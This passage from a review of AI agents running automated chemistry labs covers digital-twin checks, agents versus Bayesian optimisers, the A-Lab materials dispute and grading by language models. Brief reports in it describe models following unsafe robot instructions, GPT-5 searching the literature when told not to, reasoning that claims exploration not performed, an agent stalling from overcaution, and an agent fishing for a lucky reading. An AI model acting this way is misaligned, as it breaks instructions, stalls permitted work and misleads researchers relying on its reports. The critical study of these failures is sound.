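Drift is harder to see because no single reading looks wrong. A detector that loses 0.2% of its sensitivity with each sample will read about 17% low by the 96th (1 − 0.998⁹⁵). Measuring the same reference sample every dozen wells would reveal the decline and allow a correction. Running the samples in random order would stop the drift from consistently favouring whichever conditions came first, though it would not remove the drift.

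| Failure | What the log may show | How it appears in the results | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bottle | Successful transfers | Low values from one point onwards | Liquid sensor, weighing, order of the run |
| One failed transfer | A successful transfer | One low value, like a failed reaction | Repeat experiment, video |
| Collision | An error, if the robot senses force | Missing samples, or odd values after a spill | Force sensor, camera |
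| Drifting instrument | Normal measurements | A gradual trend | Repeated reference sample |
| Record no longer matches the bench | Normal operation, until a command becomes impossible | Plausible values attached to the wrong samples | Camera or barcode check, known sample in a fixed place |

### VERID: a digital copy of the workbench

Google Research's post *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (16 October 2026) introduces agents that design molecules and test them with laboratory robots. The agents work through software called VERID, which Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*.

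VERID maintains a digital twin of the workbench, a model that it updates as the equipment works. The twin records the position, shape and contents of every item, including the liquid height in each well. When an agent submits a block of commands, VERID copies the twin and runs the commands on the copy, skipping the waiting times. It rejects the block if, for example, a pipette would draw air from an empty well, a well would overflow, or a lid would be in the way. VERID repeats the check just before the robot starts. A schema can't do this, because a valid command may become impossible after an earlier step has emptied the well.

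During the run, VERID saves snapshots of the twin, video from above and from the side, and a log that links each line of code to the robot's movements. These records share one clock, so a person who finds a strange reading can look up what the robot was doing at that moment.

Delley and colleagues, who all work for Google, tested VERID with water and food colouring on a commercial liquid-handling robot. Dyes are cheap, and a quick colour measurement shows how much of each the robot dispensed. The agent ran on an early version of Gemini 4 Argon.

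In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips at once into a trough of dye. The simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips, which fitted.

This workaround caused a second, less obvious error. When the agent later took samples with all eight tips, the eighth gave readings 28–47% lower than expected for every dye. The likely cause seemed to be a faulty eighth channel. The agent stopped and designed an experiment to find the cause. With eight dry tips, all the channels gave matching readings. When the agent mixed with tips 2 to 8 and left the first one dry, the shortfall moved to the first channel.

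The eighth channel was therefore the accurate one. Mixing had coated the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12. Repeating the original experiment would have given the same misleading result each time. VERID's simulation could not have predicted the problem because it tracks volumes and shapes but not liquid clinging to the inside of a tip.

### A fault that a person found on video

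In another test, the agent diluted four dyes in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. The measured dilution was only 1.4- to 1.5-fold per step for three of the dyes and 1.6- to 1.8-fold for the fourth. These errors compound, so 11 steps at 1.45-fold dilute a sample only about 60-fold instead of the intended 2,048-fold.

The agent detected the discrepancy and identified poor mixing as a possible cause, which was partly right. A human operator then watched the side-view video, compared it with the log and the shape of the wells, and found two faults. The robot was pipetting at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried over 68–70% of the dye instead of half. Some tips were also pressing against the well floor, which partly blocked them and made the duplicates differ.

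The agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed how it mixed the liquid. The dilution then averaged between 1.92- and 1.99-fold per step. (Even at 1.95, eleven steps would give about 1,550-fold, so anyone who needs an accurate final concentration should still measure it.)

VERID's simulation had passed the original commands because every movement and volume was possible. The absorbance readings showed that something was wrong, and the video showed what it was. Without the video, the operator might well have accepted the agent's explanation and added more mixing at the same height.

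Both tests also stopped partway, one because of an instrument error and the other because communication failed. The twin had kept its record of the finished steps, so the agent resumed from there instead of starting again. This saves material, but it relies on the record of the last step being correct. If a connection drops halfway through a transfer, someone may have to check whether the liquid moved.

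In a third test, the agent had to work out the composition of four dye mixtures without supervision, using only an overhead camera for its measurements. When repeated measurements disagreed, it worked out that nearly empty wells produced air bubbles and that strong colours exceeded the camera's range. It wrote notes on these problems for a later agent, whose error score was 58, compared with 307 for the first (zero is perfect). The notes may account for the improvement, but each score comes from a single run, and the mixtures may have differed in difficulty. Among agents allowed only one round of experiments, the score was worse with notes (162) than without them (142).

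Delley and colleagues say that VERID also blocks combinations of chemicals that could react dangerously. Tests with water and food colouring can't show whether that works.

### AgentChemist: watching and listening

VERID relies on a commercial robot that reports its own movements. *AgentChemist* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a two-armed mobile robot that handles ordinary beakers and rubber-bulb pipettes, so the robot has to see or hear whether each step worked.

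AgentChemist represents an experiment as a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. In a titration, the robot adds a base to an acid drop by drop and records the pH. The states include pipette held, pipette filled, dispensing, waiting for the pH to settle, and finished. The software moves to the next state only after the expected event, such as a stable pH reading. If a sensor or another agent reports a problem that the system can't correct, the system alerts the user and waits for new instructions.

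The system estimates the volume added in two ways. One uses the distance the gripper has squeezed the pipette, calibrated at about 0.047 millilitres per drop. But an empty pipette can be squeezed just as far as a full one, so microphones in the gripper also listen for falling drops. The software assigns each estimate *V* a confidence γ between 0 and 1, discards any estimate with a confidence below 0.6, and combines the rest:

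*V*_combined = Σγ*V* / Σγ

Suppose the software estimates 1.00 millilitre from the gripper's movement, with a confidence of 0.9, and 0.90 millilitres from the sound, with a confidence of 0.6. The average, weighted by confidence, is 0.96 millilitres. If the pipette instead ran empty halfway, the estimate from the sound might fall to 0.50 while the estimate from the gripper stayed at 1.00. With the same confidences, the average would be 0.80, which is far too high. The software is supposed to flag estimates that disagree by more than a set amount, so a laboratory should check that limit.

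The titrations went fairly well. One ran for 7 hours and 49 minutes without an error, and three parallel runs gave acidity values within 3% of the published values. For hydrochloric acid, the endpoint came at 25.29 millilitres instead of the expected 25.00, a difference of about six drops.

The weighing results need more caution. Wei and colleagues set a maximum error of 0.12 grams and report that all ten trials succeeded, but two had errors of 0.13 and 0.15 grams. In a separate set of trials, the success rate was 98% on a tidy bench and 94% with extra beakers in view. If those trials also counted errors above the limit as successes, the true rates would be lower.

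Wei and colleagues also compared how accurately different versions of the system detected anomalies. The standard version was 94% accurate, a version with older language models 89%, and one with no language models 73%. As with hazard checks, overall accuracy doesn't distinguish missed faults from false alarms. The system also has difficulty detecting colourless liquids in transparent containers, misclassifies noise as real events, and cannot correct for slow sensor drift. Drift matters in a titration that lasts nearly eight hours, because the pH meter has time to drift during the run.

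### Self-Building Labs: what ran and what was simulated

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give agents running on GPT-6 Astra a scientific goal and photographs of a laboratory. The agents build a digital twin, write the robot's skills and connect the instruments into a workflow. The paper, dated 16 November, reports both physical experiments and simulations, and its broadest claims about scale are based on the simulations.

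| Work | How it was done | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making light-emitting nanocrystals in 96 wells | Physically: 236 liquid-handling commands and 19 robotic stages | Prepared the solutions, filled the source plate, approved the plan |
| Loading a plate into a chromatography instrument | Physically: 32 robot actions | Attached a magnetic fixture to the drawer, supplied measurements |
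| Running light-driven reactions in a flow system | Physically | Supplied needle depths, advice on priming the tubes and details of the stocks |
| Printing and installing a vial holder | Physically | Had designed the device that the holder fits |
| Rearranging equipment inside a glovebox | In simulation | Supplied the task and the existing equipment |
| Preparing buffers across several workstations | In simulation | Supplied the goal and photographs |
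| Carrying samples between floors | In simulation | Supplied a plan of the building |

The physical work exposed problems that a simulation would have missed. Some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell whether a step had worked. The cameras and the digital twin weren't precise enough to guide a plate into a tight holder. The robot could fit the plate only after the agent began using force sensors, which showed when the plate was touching an edge.

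Force sensing also matters for collisions. The agents check a planned arm movement against the objects in the twin, but the program that carries out the movement checks only the limits of the arm's joints. If someone puts a box on the bench after the agents plan the movement, the system may not detect the box until the arm touches it. In a simulated jam, a safety rule triggered a stop once the force had changed by 3 newtons. The arm took 0.2 seconds to stop, and the force reached 7.0 newtons. Without the rule, the force reached 20.1 newtons after one second.

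In the flow system, a failed liquid transfer could have been mistaken for a poor reaction. Five optical sensors along the tubing detected whether liquid or gas was passing. In one run, the portion of liquid broke into fragments, and the analysis excluded that run before scoring it. Its product measure was 0.305, while an intact run under the same conditions gave 0.360. The seven valid runs ranged from 0.299 to 0.360, so this difference was almost as large as the whole range the campaign was meant to explain. One pair of runs can't prove that the fragmentation lowered the result, but a system that recorded only the final measurement would have treated 0.305 as an ordinary poor yield and might have concluded that the conditions were worse than they were.

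### When the agent departs from its instructions

Equipment can work correctly while the agent does the wrong thing. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) examines this on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The agent system, AILA, tuned the microscope's settings, located steps on a surface at high resolution, and measured how roughness changed with the force on the tip.

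The study separates four kinds of error: not following the instruction, choosing the wrong agent, choosing the wrong tool, and writing faulty code. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but an agent that ignores part of an instruction may produce a clear, normal-looking image of the wrong area or at the wrong setting. Comparing the finished run with the original request can catch this mistake, which would be missed by checking only that the microscope worked.

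The study first appeared in January 2025, long before GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so its error rates may be a poor guide to current agents. Newer models still need outside limits, though. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions, and conclude that a laboratory's safeguards must not depend on the model refusing such instructions.

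### The work left to people

Much of the remaining human work is physical. People still mix stock solutions, fill source plates, attach fixtures and supply measurements that the robot can't make. On the flow system, the cameras could not show how deep the needle should go into a vial, so an operator had to help. These tasks may take only minutes, but a mistake in one can ruin every later step.

People also have to settle decisions that the agents handle badly. While developing their system, Bai and colleagues saw agents act on assumptions they should have checked, and move so cautiously that the work stalled. Some agents disagreed and repeated the same exchange until a person stepped in. Reading every message isn't practical, because the agents retrieve documents and run code too quickly for someone to follow continuously. Bai and colleagues recommend that the system show people the assumptions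 and conflicting evidence behind a decision.

In VERID's supervised tests, a person's approval applied only to the exact script that had passed the simulation, so the agent could not change the script afterwards. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, reported in October 2026 that Google considers its system a research prototype. Google's researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

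It is not yet clear how much labour these systems save. An agent built the digital twin of the flow system and a model of its tubing in about 90 minutes. This work normally needs a specialist, but the 90 minutes do not include the physical trials that followed or the time people spent helping. Bai and colleagues did not measure whether repeated use reduces the engineering effort and human intervention that each new experiment needs, and leave that to future work.

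## Reading the measurements and choosing the next experiment

After a run, a person or program has to use the measurements to identify what the experiment made, then choose what to try next. Either step can go wrong even when all the equipment works normally.

### How A-Lab identified its powders

The best-known dispute over automated interpretation concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

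In A-Lab, machine-learning models smaller than language models proposed the ingredients and temperatures, based on recipes from published papers. When a proposed recipe failed, another algorithm suggested a new one from calculated reaction energies and earlier results. No language model agent ran A-Lab, but the case is relevant here because software also judged what each powder contained, a job that laboratories now give to agents.

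A-Lab examined its powders by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks at angles that depend on how a crystal's atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models identified the compounds most likely to produce those peaks. Another program then ran Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjusts details of the structure, such as the spacing of the atoms, until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The refinement also estimates how much of each compound is present. Once the target made up more than half of the sample, A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe.

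A close match doesn't prove the proposed structure is right, because different structures can give almost the same pattern. A-Lab's targets made this problem worse. They came from a database of calculated structures in which every element has its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two metals often share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder. Many of the targets were ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

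### The reanalysis and the correction

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 compounds classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help, and found at least one problem, and in some cases several, with 35 of them.

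| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

One of the 36 was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted structure, the two metals have separate positions, which would produce an extra peak near 21°, but the measured pattern has none. It fits a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a mixture it changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The powder's value was 4.203, about 26% of the way from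 magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. This is close to the 25% expected for Mg₃NiO₄, in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel.

Sometimes the peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern can't show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Leeman and colleagues discuss an oxide of lead, tin and antimony whose ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays about equally.

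Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and don't present their own fits as definitive, but their main objection doesn't depend on the exact fits. They argue that researchers who claim a new material need to test whether known compounds, including leftover ingredients, explain the pattern just as well, because a search for evidence of the target alone will often find some.

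Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's senior scientists, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) later published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, but could not settle the other four with X-rays alone. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

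The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, therefore reports 36 successes from 57 targets. These are not the 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined. The paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which is a reasonable test of whether the laboratory can make its targets but doesn't answer the objection about novelty. A summary line in the PubMed Central copy still makes the withdrawn claim that A-Lab produced 41 novel compounds.

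An agent that reads spectra can make the same kind of mistake and explain it more persuasively. A reviewer should look for the other explanations that the agent ruled out. The Toronto agent, for example, used isotope peaks to test whether a signal came from the dye. For a supposedly new solid, the reviewer should also look for a separate measurement of which elements it contains.

### How an optimiser and a language model choose

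A false identification also affects which experiment comes next, because A-Lab stopped working on a target once the synthesis appeared to have succeeded. Even with correct measurements, a laboratory needs a good way to choose its next experiment.

A Bayesian optimiser scores every untried experiment from its predicted result μ and uncertainty σ, using a formula called an acquisition function. The weighted sum described earlier is one such formula. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment should beat the best result so far, with any worse result counted as zero:

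EI = (μ − *f*)Φ(*Z*) + σφ(*Z*), where *Z* = (μ − *f*)/σ

Here *f* is the best result so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the earlier example, the predicted yield was 70 ± 2% for condition A and 60 ± 15% for condition B. If the best yield so far is 68%, the expected improvement is about 2.2 percentage points for A and 2.8 for B. The optimiser picks B because, although it will probably give a lower yield than A, it has a fair chance of giving a much higher one.

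A language model receives the goal, the permitted ingredients and the results so far, then writes some reasoning and a list of experiments to run next. It can use chemistry from its training data, but unless it runs code or calls an optimiser, nothing calculates how uncertain its guesses are.

Chemical knowledge can save a lot of experiments. A group at the University of Liverpool once used a Bayesian optimiser on a reaction with three optional dyes, all of which harmed the reaction. The optimiser had to learn this separately for each dye because it had no information that they belonged to the same class. A language model can infer that dyes in general harm the reaction and drop all three.

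### Hybrids and language models in simulated experiments

The Liverpool group later compared the two methods on a simulation of that reaction, in which light and a catalyst produce hydrogen from water (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*). They gave each method 150 experiments in batches of ten, with ten ingredients to adjust, and repeated each campaign 20 times. Their hybrid starts with 50 experiments proposed by a language model, then switches between the optimiser and the model depending on progress and uncertainty. The highest possible rate in the simulation was 28.37 micromoles of hydrogen per hour.

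| Method | Average best rate after 150 experiments | Runs that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 alone | 21.3 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5 hybrid | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| o3 hybrid | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |
| o3 alone | 26.2 | 9 of 20 |

The optimiser started with 50 random experiments, nearly all of which produced almost no hydrogen, so a bad start could explain why it did worse than o3. Cissé and colleagues checked this by giving both the same 50 starting experiments. On average, o3 still reached 24.6 and the optimiser reached 12.0.

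Batch size explains some of the gap. With batches of three and a shorter starting phase, the optimiser improved to 18.4, while o3 hardly changed, at 26.6. Language models working alone did best with one experiment at a time. The optimiser was also fairly simple, and a version designed for problems with many variables did better, though not as well as the hybrids.

A second simulation involved throwing a ball at a target in pétanque, with seven settings to adjust. The optimiser averaged 52.6 points out of 100, the o3 hybrid 98.2 and o3 alone 99.5. The problem is hard for a statistical model because tiny changes in speed or angle ruin a good throw, but the physics is standard textbook material.

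Prior publications could also have helped with the hydrogen problem, because the models sometimes found the group's earlier paper on that reaction. When Cissé and colleagues told GPT-5 not to search the literature, it still did so at least once in half of the 20 runs. Average performance was about the same with and without searching, apparently because misleading papers cancelled out the helpful ones.

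The language models sometimes failed badly. In one hybrid run, GPT-5 wrongly concluded that adding a base reduced the rate, although the best mixture contains two bases. That run ended at 12.77. In another, a Gemini model repeatedly wrote its first proposals in the wrong format, so the software substituted random ones, and the run ended at 9.25. Such runs are hard to see in an average over 20, but a laboratory with only enough material for one campaign might get one of them.

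Cissé and colleagues also gave the o3 hybrid deliberately bad advice, including a suggestion to add dyes. After 25 experiments, its average rate was 2.0, compared with 10.5 without the advice. By the end, the averages were 20.8 with the advice and 25.3 without it. The hybrid recovered at least partly in 19 of the 20 runs, which is good evidence that it was learning from its results. In the remaining run, the model kept proposing dyes to the end and then recommended further research on them.

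### Replacing the results with false ones

A high score doesn't show that a language model learned from the experiments, because it might have proposed the same good candidates without seeing the results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested this by shuffling the results after each round, so that each candidate was paired with the outcome of a different one. The model saw the same set of numbers, but they no longer indicated which candidates were good.

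The models had to find genes that produce a particular effect in a cell when switched off. Each of the five datasets had over 18,000 genes, and the models chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. The figures below are the total numbers of successful genes found across the datasets, averaged over five runs.

| Model | With true results | With shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 195 |
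| Qwen 2 7B | 139 | 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |

None of the three did better with true results than with shuffled ones. Choosing genes at random found 152. Qwen did no better than that with either set of results, so it had no advantage for shuffling to remove. Claude found far more genes than random choice with both sets, which suggests that it relied on what it already knew about genes. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to open-source models in the published conference abstract but extend it to closed models in the longer version.

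The models' prior knowledge was still useful. In a hybrid method, a language model named five promising genes per round and ordinary software filled the batch with similar ones. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best version found 454 successful genes, compared with 240 when the software picked the five starting genes at random. Results were less favourable in a comparable test on three sets of molecules. On two of the sets, a simple statistical method beat every language-model hybrid tested with the same molecular descriptions.

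A later test was less conclusive. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes an optimiser in which a language model maintains hypotheses and revises them after each round. On a dataset about growing retinal cells, the final result was slightly better with true feedback than with shuffled feedback, by 0.028 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.085), but progress during the runs was slightly worse on average with true feedback. The test used only six pairs of runs. It also shuffled only the feedback for the hypotheses, while the part that predicted outcomes kept the true data, so it can't show whether the whole system would have worked with false results.

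### Seven datasets with the names removed

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) with statistical methods that other researchers had published for similar problems. The seven datasets covered two reactions, two proteins, short peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. Each campaign had ten rounds of three to ten experiments, and the results came from a table of existing measurements.

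The scoring gave 0 to random selection and 1 to the best statistical method on each dataset. If random selection scored 40 on the raw measure, the best method 60 and a language model 55, the model's score would be 0.75. This is a strict standard, because a laboratory starting a new project doesn't know which statistical method will work best. The language models beat the best method on the solar-cell molecules and the peptides but fell short on the other datasets. Averaged over all seven datasets, no language model configuration matched the best method, and none decisively beat the average statistical baseline.

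Akke and colleagues ran each task in three versions to find out what the models were relying on. The first gave the real names and chemical descriptions. The second kept the descriptions but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third replaced the chemical options with unrelated ones, such as a Lamborghini, a birch or a bird, that gave the same results.

The models often performed similarly with real names and with labels, so they seemed to be using the descriptions and not just recalling familiar compounds. But amino acids kept their names in both versions, so this is a weak test for the proteins and peptides. Compared with the version about cars and trees, full chemical information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments. The 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so the true benefit could be zero. Chemical knowledge also sometimes hurt performance, as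 in one reaction where GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that worked best.

Akke and colleagues then measured how strongly the models reacted to results. They had another language model read the written reasoning and estimate how likely each option seemed to be the best. A rational reasoner can't predict which way it will next revise its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have revised them. If its beliefs keep swinging back and forth, it is overreacting to each result.

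The usual calculation compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, with the fall in uncertainty, which is measured as *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a model's estimate that a ligand is the best rises from 50% to 90%. The movement is 0.4², or 0.16, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. If the estimate then drops back to 50% and returns to 90%, the total movement is 0.48, but the uncertainty has still fallen by only 0.16. Movement that exceeds the fall in uncertainty, when averaged over many campaigns, indicates that the model overreacts.

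All five models overreacted to feedback, whether or not they had the chemical names. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. This conflicts with the idea that language models simply ignore feedback. The pattern resembles the GPT-5 run in which the model gave up on bases too early.

The models also explored less than their reasoning texts suggested. Exploration was mentioned in 92% of these texts, but models without a tool mostly picked candidates close to ones they had already tried. How strongly a model stated an intention to explore was unrelated to how unusual its choices were. Giving the models a statistical tool helped somewhat. Removing the list of past results from the conversation, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool, made them explore more widely but had no consistent effect on performance.

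Akke and colleagues suggest that this habit could explain the shuffled-outcome result. Shuffling changes the numbers but not the candidates in the conversation, so a model that stays close to those candidates may choose similar ones with or without shuffling. This explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the shuffled test on their own models.

### An agent that supervises the optimiser

In La Agente Óptima, the system whose robot checks were described earlier, the language model usually leaves the repeated choice of the next experiment to a Bayesian optimiser. A researcher describes the goal in ordinary language, and a specialist agent writes a program that connects the optimiser to the instrument. The program runs the optimisation loop with fixed settings. The main agent steps in when something needs interpreting or the plan has to change, and it can propose an experiment directly.

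The optimiser's records stay outside the conversation and include, for each suggestion, the predicted result, the uncertainty and the score that led to the choice. A reviewer can therefore check why the optimiser picked an experiment, which is much harder when the only explanation is a language model's reasoning.

Möller and colleagues tried the system on two physical platforms. On one, it adjusted a liquid mixture, aiming for a droplet that would meet a surface at an angle of 65°, give or take 1°. The agent found and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and the best angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target and recommended changing them, whereas an optimiser alone would have kept searching until the budget ran out. Möller and colleagues agree with the agent's conclusion, though one campaign can't rule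 out that some mixture would have worked.

On the other platform, the flow-chemistry robot, the yield rose from 30% to 59% over five days and 23 experiments. The campaign cost less than one directed by people, even including the substantial cost of running the language model, and it used much less starting material. This shows that the arrangement can work on real equipment, but measuring how much the agent added to the optimiser's choices would require running the same campaign with the optimiser alone.

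### Matching colours with a robot

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. The robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, then measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The goal was to match the readings of a hidden mixture. Each method had 48 attempts, one at a time, at each of three targets.

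The language model, Claude Opus 5, could run Python code. It was given only inputs called *x* and outputs called *y*, with no indication that the task involved colours.

| Target | Attempts needed by Bayesian optimisation | Attempts needed by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The optimiser's first 12 mixtures were random, so Claude had matched two of the targets before the optimiser began choosing mixtures based on the readings. Claude started with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids, which is a sensible way to learn how each liquid affects the readings. Part of its lead therefore came from a better starting plan. That plan can't explain the result for target 3, which the optimiser failed to match even after 36 further attempts.

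Claude fitted straight lines and curves to the results and changed its approach as it went. It had access to a Bayesian optimisation library but never used it for that purpose. The task was disguised, so Claude's success can't have come from knowledge of dyes, and its code could hardly have fitted useful curves without the data. This is stronger evidence that Claude learned from results than a high score on a familiar reaction would be.

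Each method was run only once on each target, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The optimiser also finished with a smaller error on target 2. After Claude judged that the remaining error was just measurement noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to try to get a lucky reading. Its best reading may therefore be partly due to luck, so a laboratory should measure the winning mixture several more times and report the average.

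### Why the comparisons disagree

| Study | Language models | Experiments per batch | Source of results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Small open models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 128 | Recorded gene data | Statistical methods usually ahead |
| Cissé and colleagues | o3, GPT-5 and others | 1 to 10 | Simulation | Language models and hybrids ahead |
| Akke and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others | 3 to 10 | Recorded measurements | No language model reliably ahead |
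| Qin and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 with code | 1 | Physical robot | Language model faster on three targets |

Newer models explain some of the difference. When the Liverpool group used GPT-4o mini alone in an earlier study, rates levelled off much lower than with the hybrid, whereas o3 alone slightly outperformed its hybrid. But the models that Akke and colleagues tested are newer than o3 and had no reliable advantage, so newer models can't be the whole explanation.

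The strength of the competing optimiser probably matters at least as much. Cissé and colleagues used a general-purpose method on a problem with ten ingredients, several of which a chemist would quickly discard. Akke and colleagues used statistical models chosen for their datasets and scored the language models against the best of these. A finding that language models beat Bayesian optimisation may therefore not hold for a different optimiser.

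Prior knowledge helps most when the problem resembles well-documented chemistry and a general rule, such as avoiding dyes, eliminates many options, and less when all the options look reasonable. Batch size also matters, because a model that proposes one experiment at a time can reconsider after every result, while one that has to name 128 genes at once chooses most of them without feedback.

Researchers can easily repeat a campaign 20 times with simulations or recorded data, but these leave out most of the faults that occur at the bench. Physical tests include those faults but are repeated only a few times. When Liverpool later compared a language model with chemists on real catalysts, in work that Möller and colleagues cite, the model kept to a narrow range of mixtures.

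### Checks for an agent that ignores its data

The written reasoning is not enough to show whether an agent is using its results, since the models that said they were exploring mostly weren't. These checks compare what the agent does under different conditions:

| Check | Sign that the agent ignores its results | What could mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcomes | It does as well as with true outcomes, and better than random selection | Too few repeats, or a habit of staying near earlier candidates |
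| Remove the chemical names and descriptions | Its advantage over random selection disappears | Remaining clues may reveal what the options are |
| Give it false advice at the start | It keeps following the advice after results contradict it | In a hybrid, the optimiser may be responsible for the recovery |

Any such test needs to include random selection for comparison. Without it, a model that has learned nothing and has no prior knowledge can look the same as one that relies on excellent prior knowledge.

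A laboratory can run a smaller version of the shuffled test on saved records, since repeating a physical campaign with false results would waste material. The laboratory gives the agent the same history several times with the true outcomes and several times with shuffled ones, then compares the experiments it proposes next. Each version is repeated because a language model may propose different experiments even when given the same input.

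## Writing the summary and the report

An agent can write a fluent account of its results even when it has misread or ignored them. People use "summary" for two kinds of account. The running summary is a condensed history that the agent reads instead of the full conversation, so it serves as the agent's memory. The report is the account that a person reads.

If the running summary contains a mistake, the agent may choose poor experiments for the rest of the campaign, and people may never notice because they rarely read the summary. A mistake in the report misleads people, such as a chemist trying to repeat the reaction or a manager deciding whether to fund more work, and can occur even if every experiment went well.

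If the agent writes its report from the running summary instead of the original files, anything missing from the summary will also be missing from the report.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a robot tests 12 sets of conditions in duplicate. Both sample transfers fail for one set, so it has no data. The best set gives yields of 64% and 72%. The plan called for 40 microlitres of base (two equivalents) in each well, but the well that gave 64% received only 36. The agent writes: "Tested 12 conditions. Best yield 68%, with two equivalents of base."

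An agent might write that the robot tested 12 conditions when it tested only 11. If this error goes into the running summary, the agent will probably never return to the twelfth condition, and if it goes into the report, readers will think the search was wider than it was.

The average of 68% also leaves out the eight-point gap between duplicates. An agent that keeps only the average may reject other conditions that gave 65%, although they could be equally good. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether a later five-point improvement is real or just variation between runs.

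One well received less base, only 1.8 equivalents, which might explain its lower yield. Without the measured volume, neither the agent nor the reader can consider that explanation.

Repeated summarising makes such losses more likely, as do extra hand-offs between agents. No published study of a chemistry agent appears to have measured how much information running summaries lose, though the Liverpool group found that some summaries of its experimental batches were wrong. A laboratory can limit the damage by keeping failed runs, repeat measurements and actual amounts in a file that the agent consults before each decision, as the Toronto agent does with its saved records.

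### A grader misled by fluent answers

Developers often use a second language model to judge written work because expert readers are slow and expensive. An early chemistry test showed that this can fail badly.

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* compares ChemCrow, which uses GPT-4 with chemistry tools, to GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning. The ChemCrow team wrote the tasks with expert chemists. Four chemists scored every answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task. EvaluatorGPT, a language model prompted to act as a teacher assessing students, graded the same answers.

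The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow. Ramos and colleagues give its average human rating as 9.24 out of 10, compared with 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. EvaluatorGPT rated GPT-4's answers higher. Its comments typically praised answers that were fluent and seemed complete, but it lacked the chemistry knowledge to detect the factual errors that the chemists found in them.

EvaluatorGPT and the chemists disagreed partly because they used different criteria. The developers told EvaluatorGPT to consider only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was right, while the chemists also scored the facts. The chemists rated ChemCrow and GPT-4 about equally on reasoning alone. The tasks also favoured ChemCrow, since the team chose them to test the use of chemistry tools. GPT-4 did better on a few easy tasks, such as planning a synthesis of paracetamol, which it could answer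 from memory.

### Picking out the key findings

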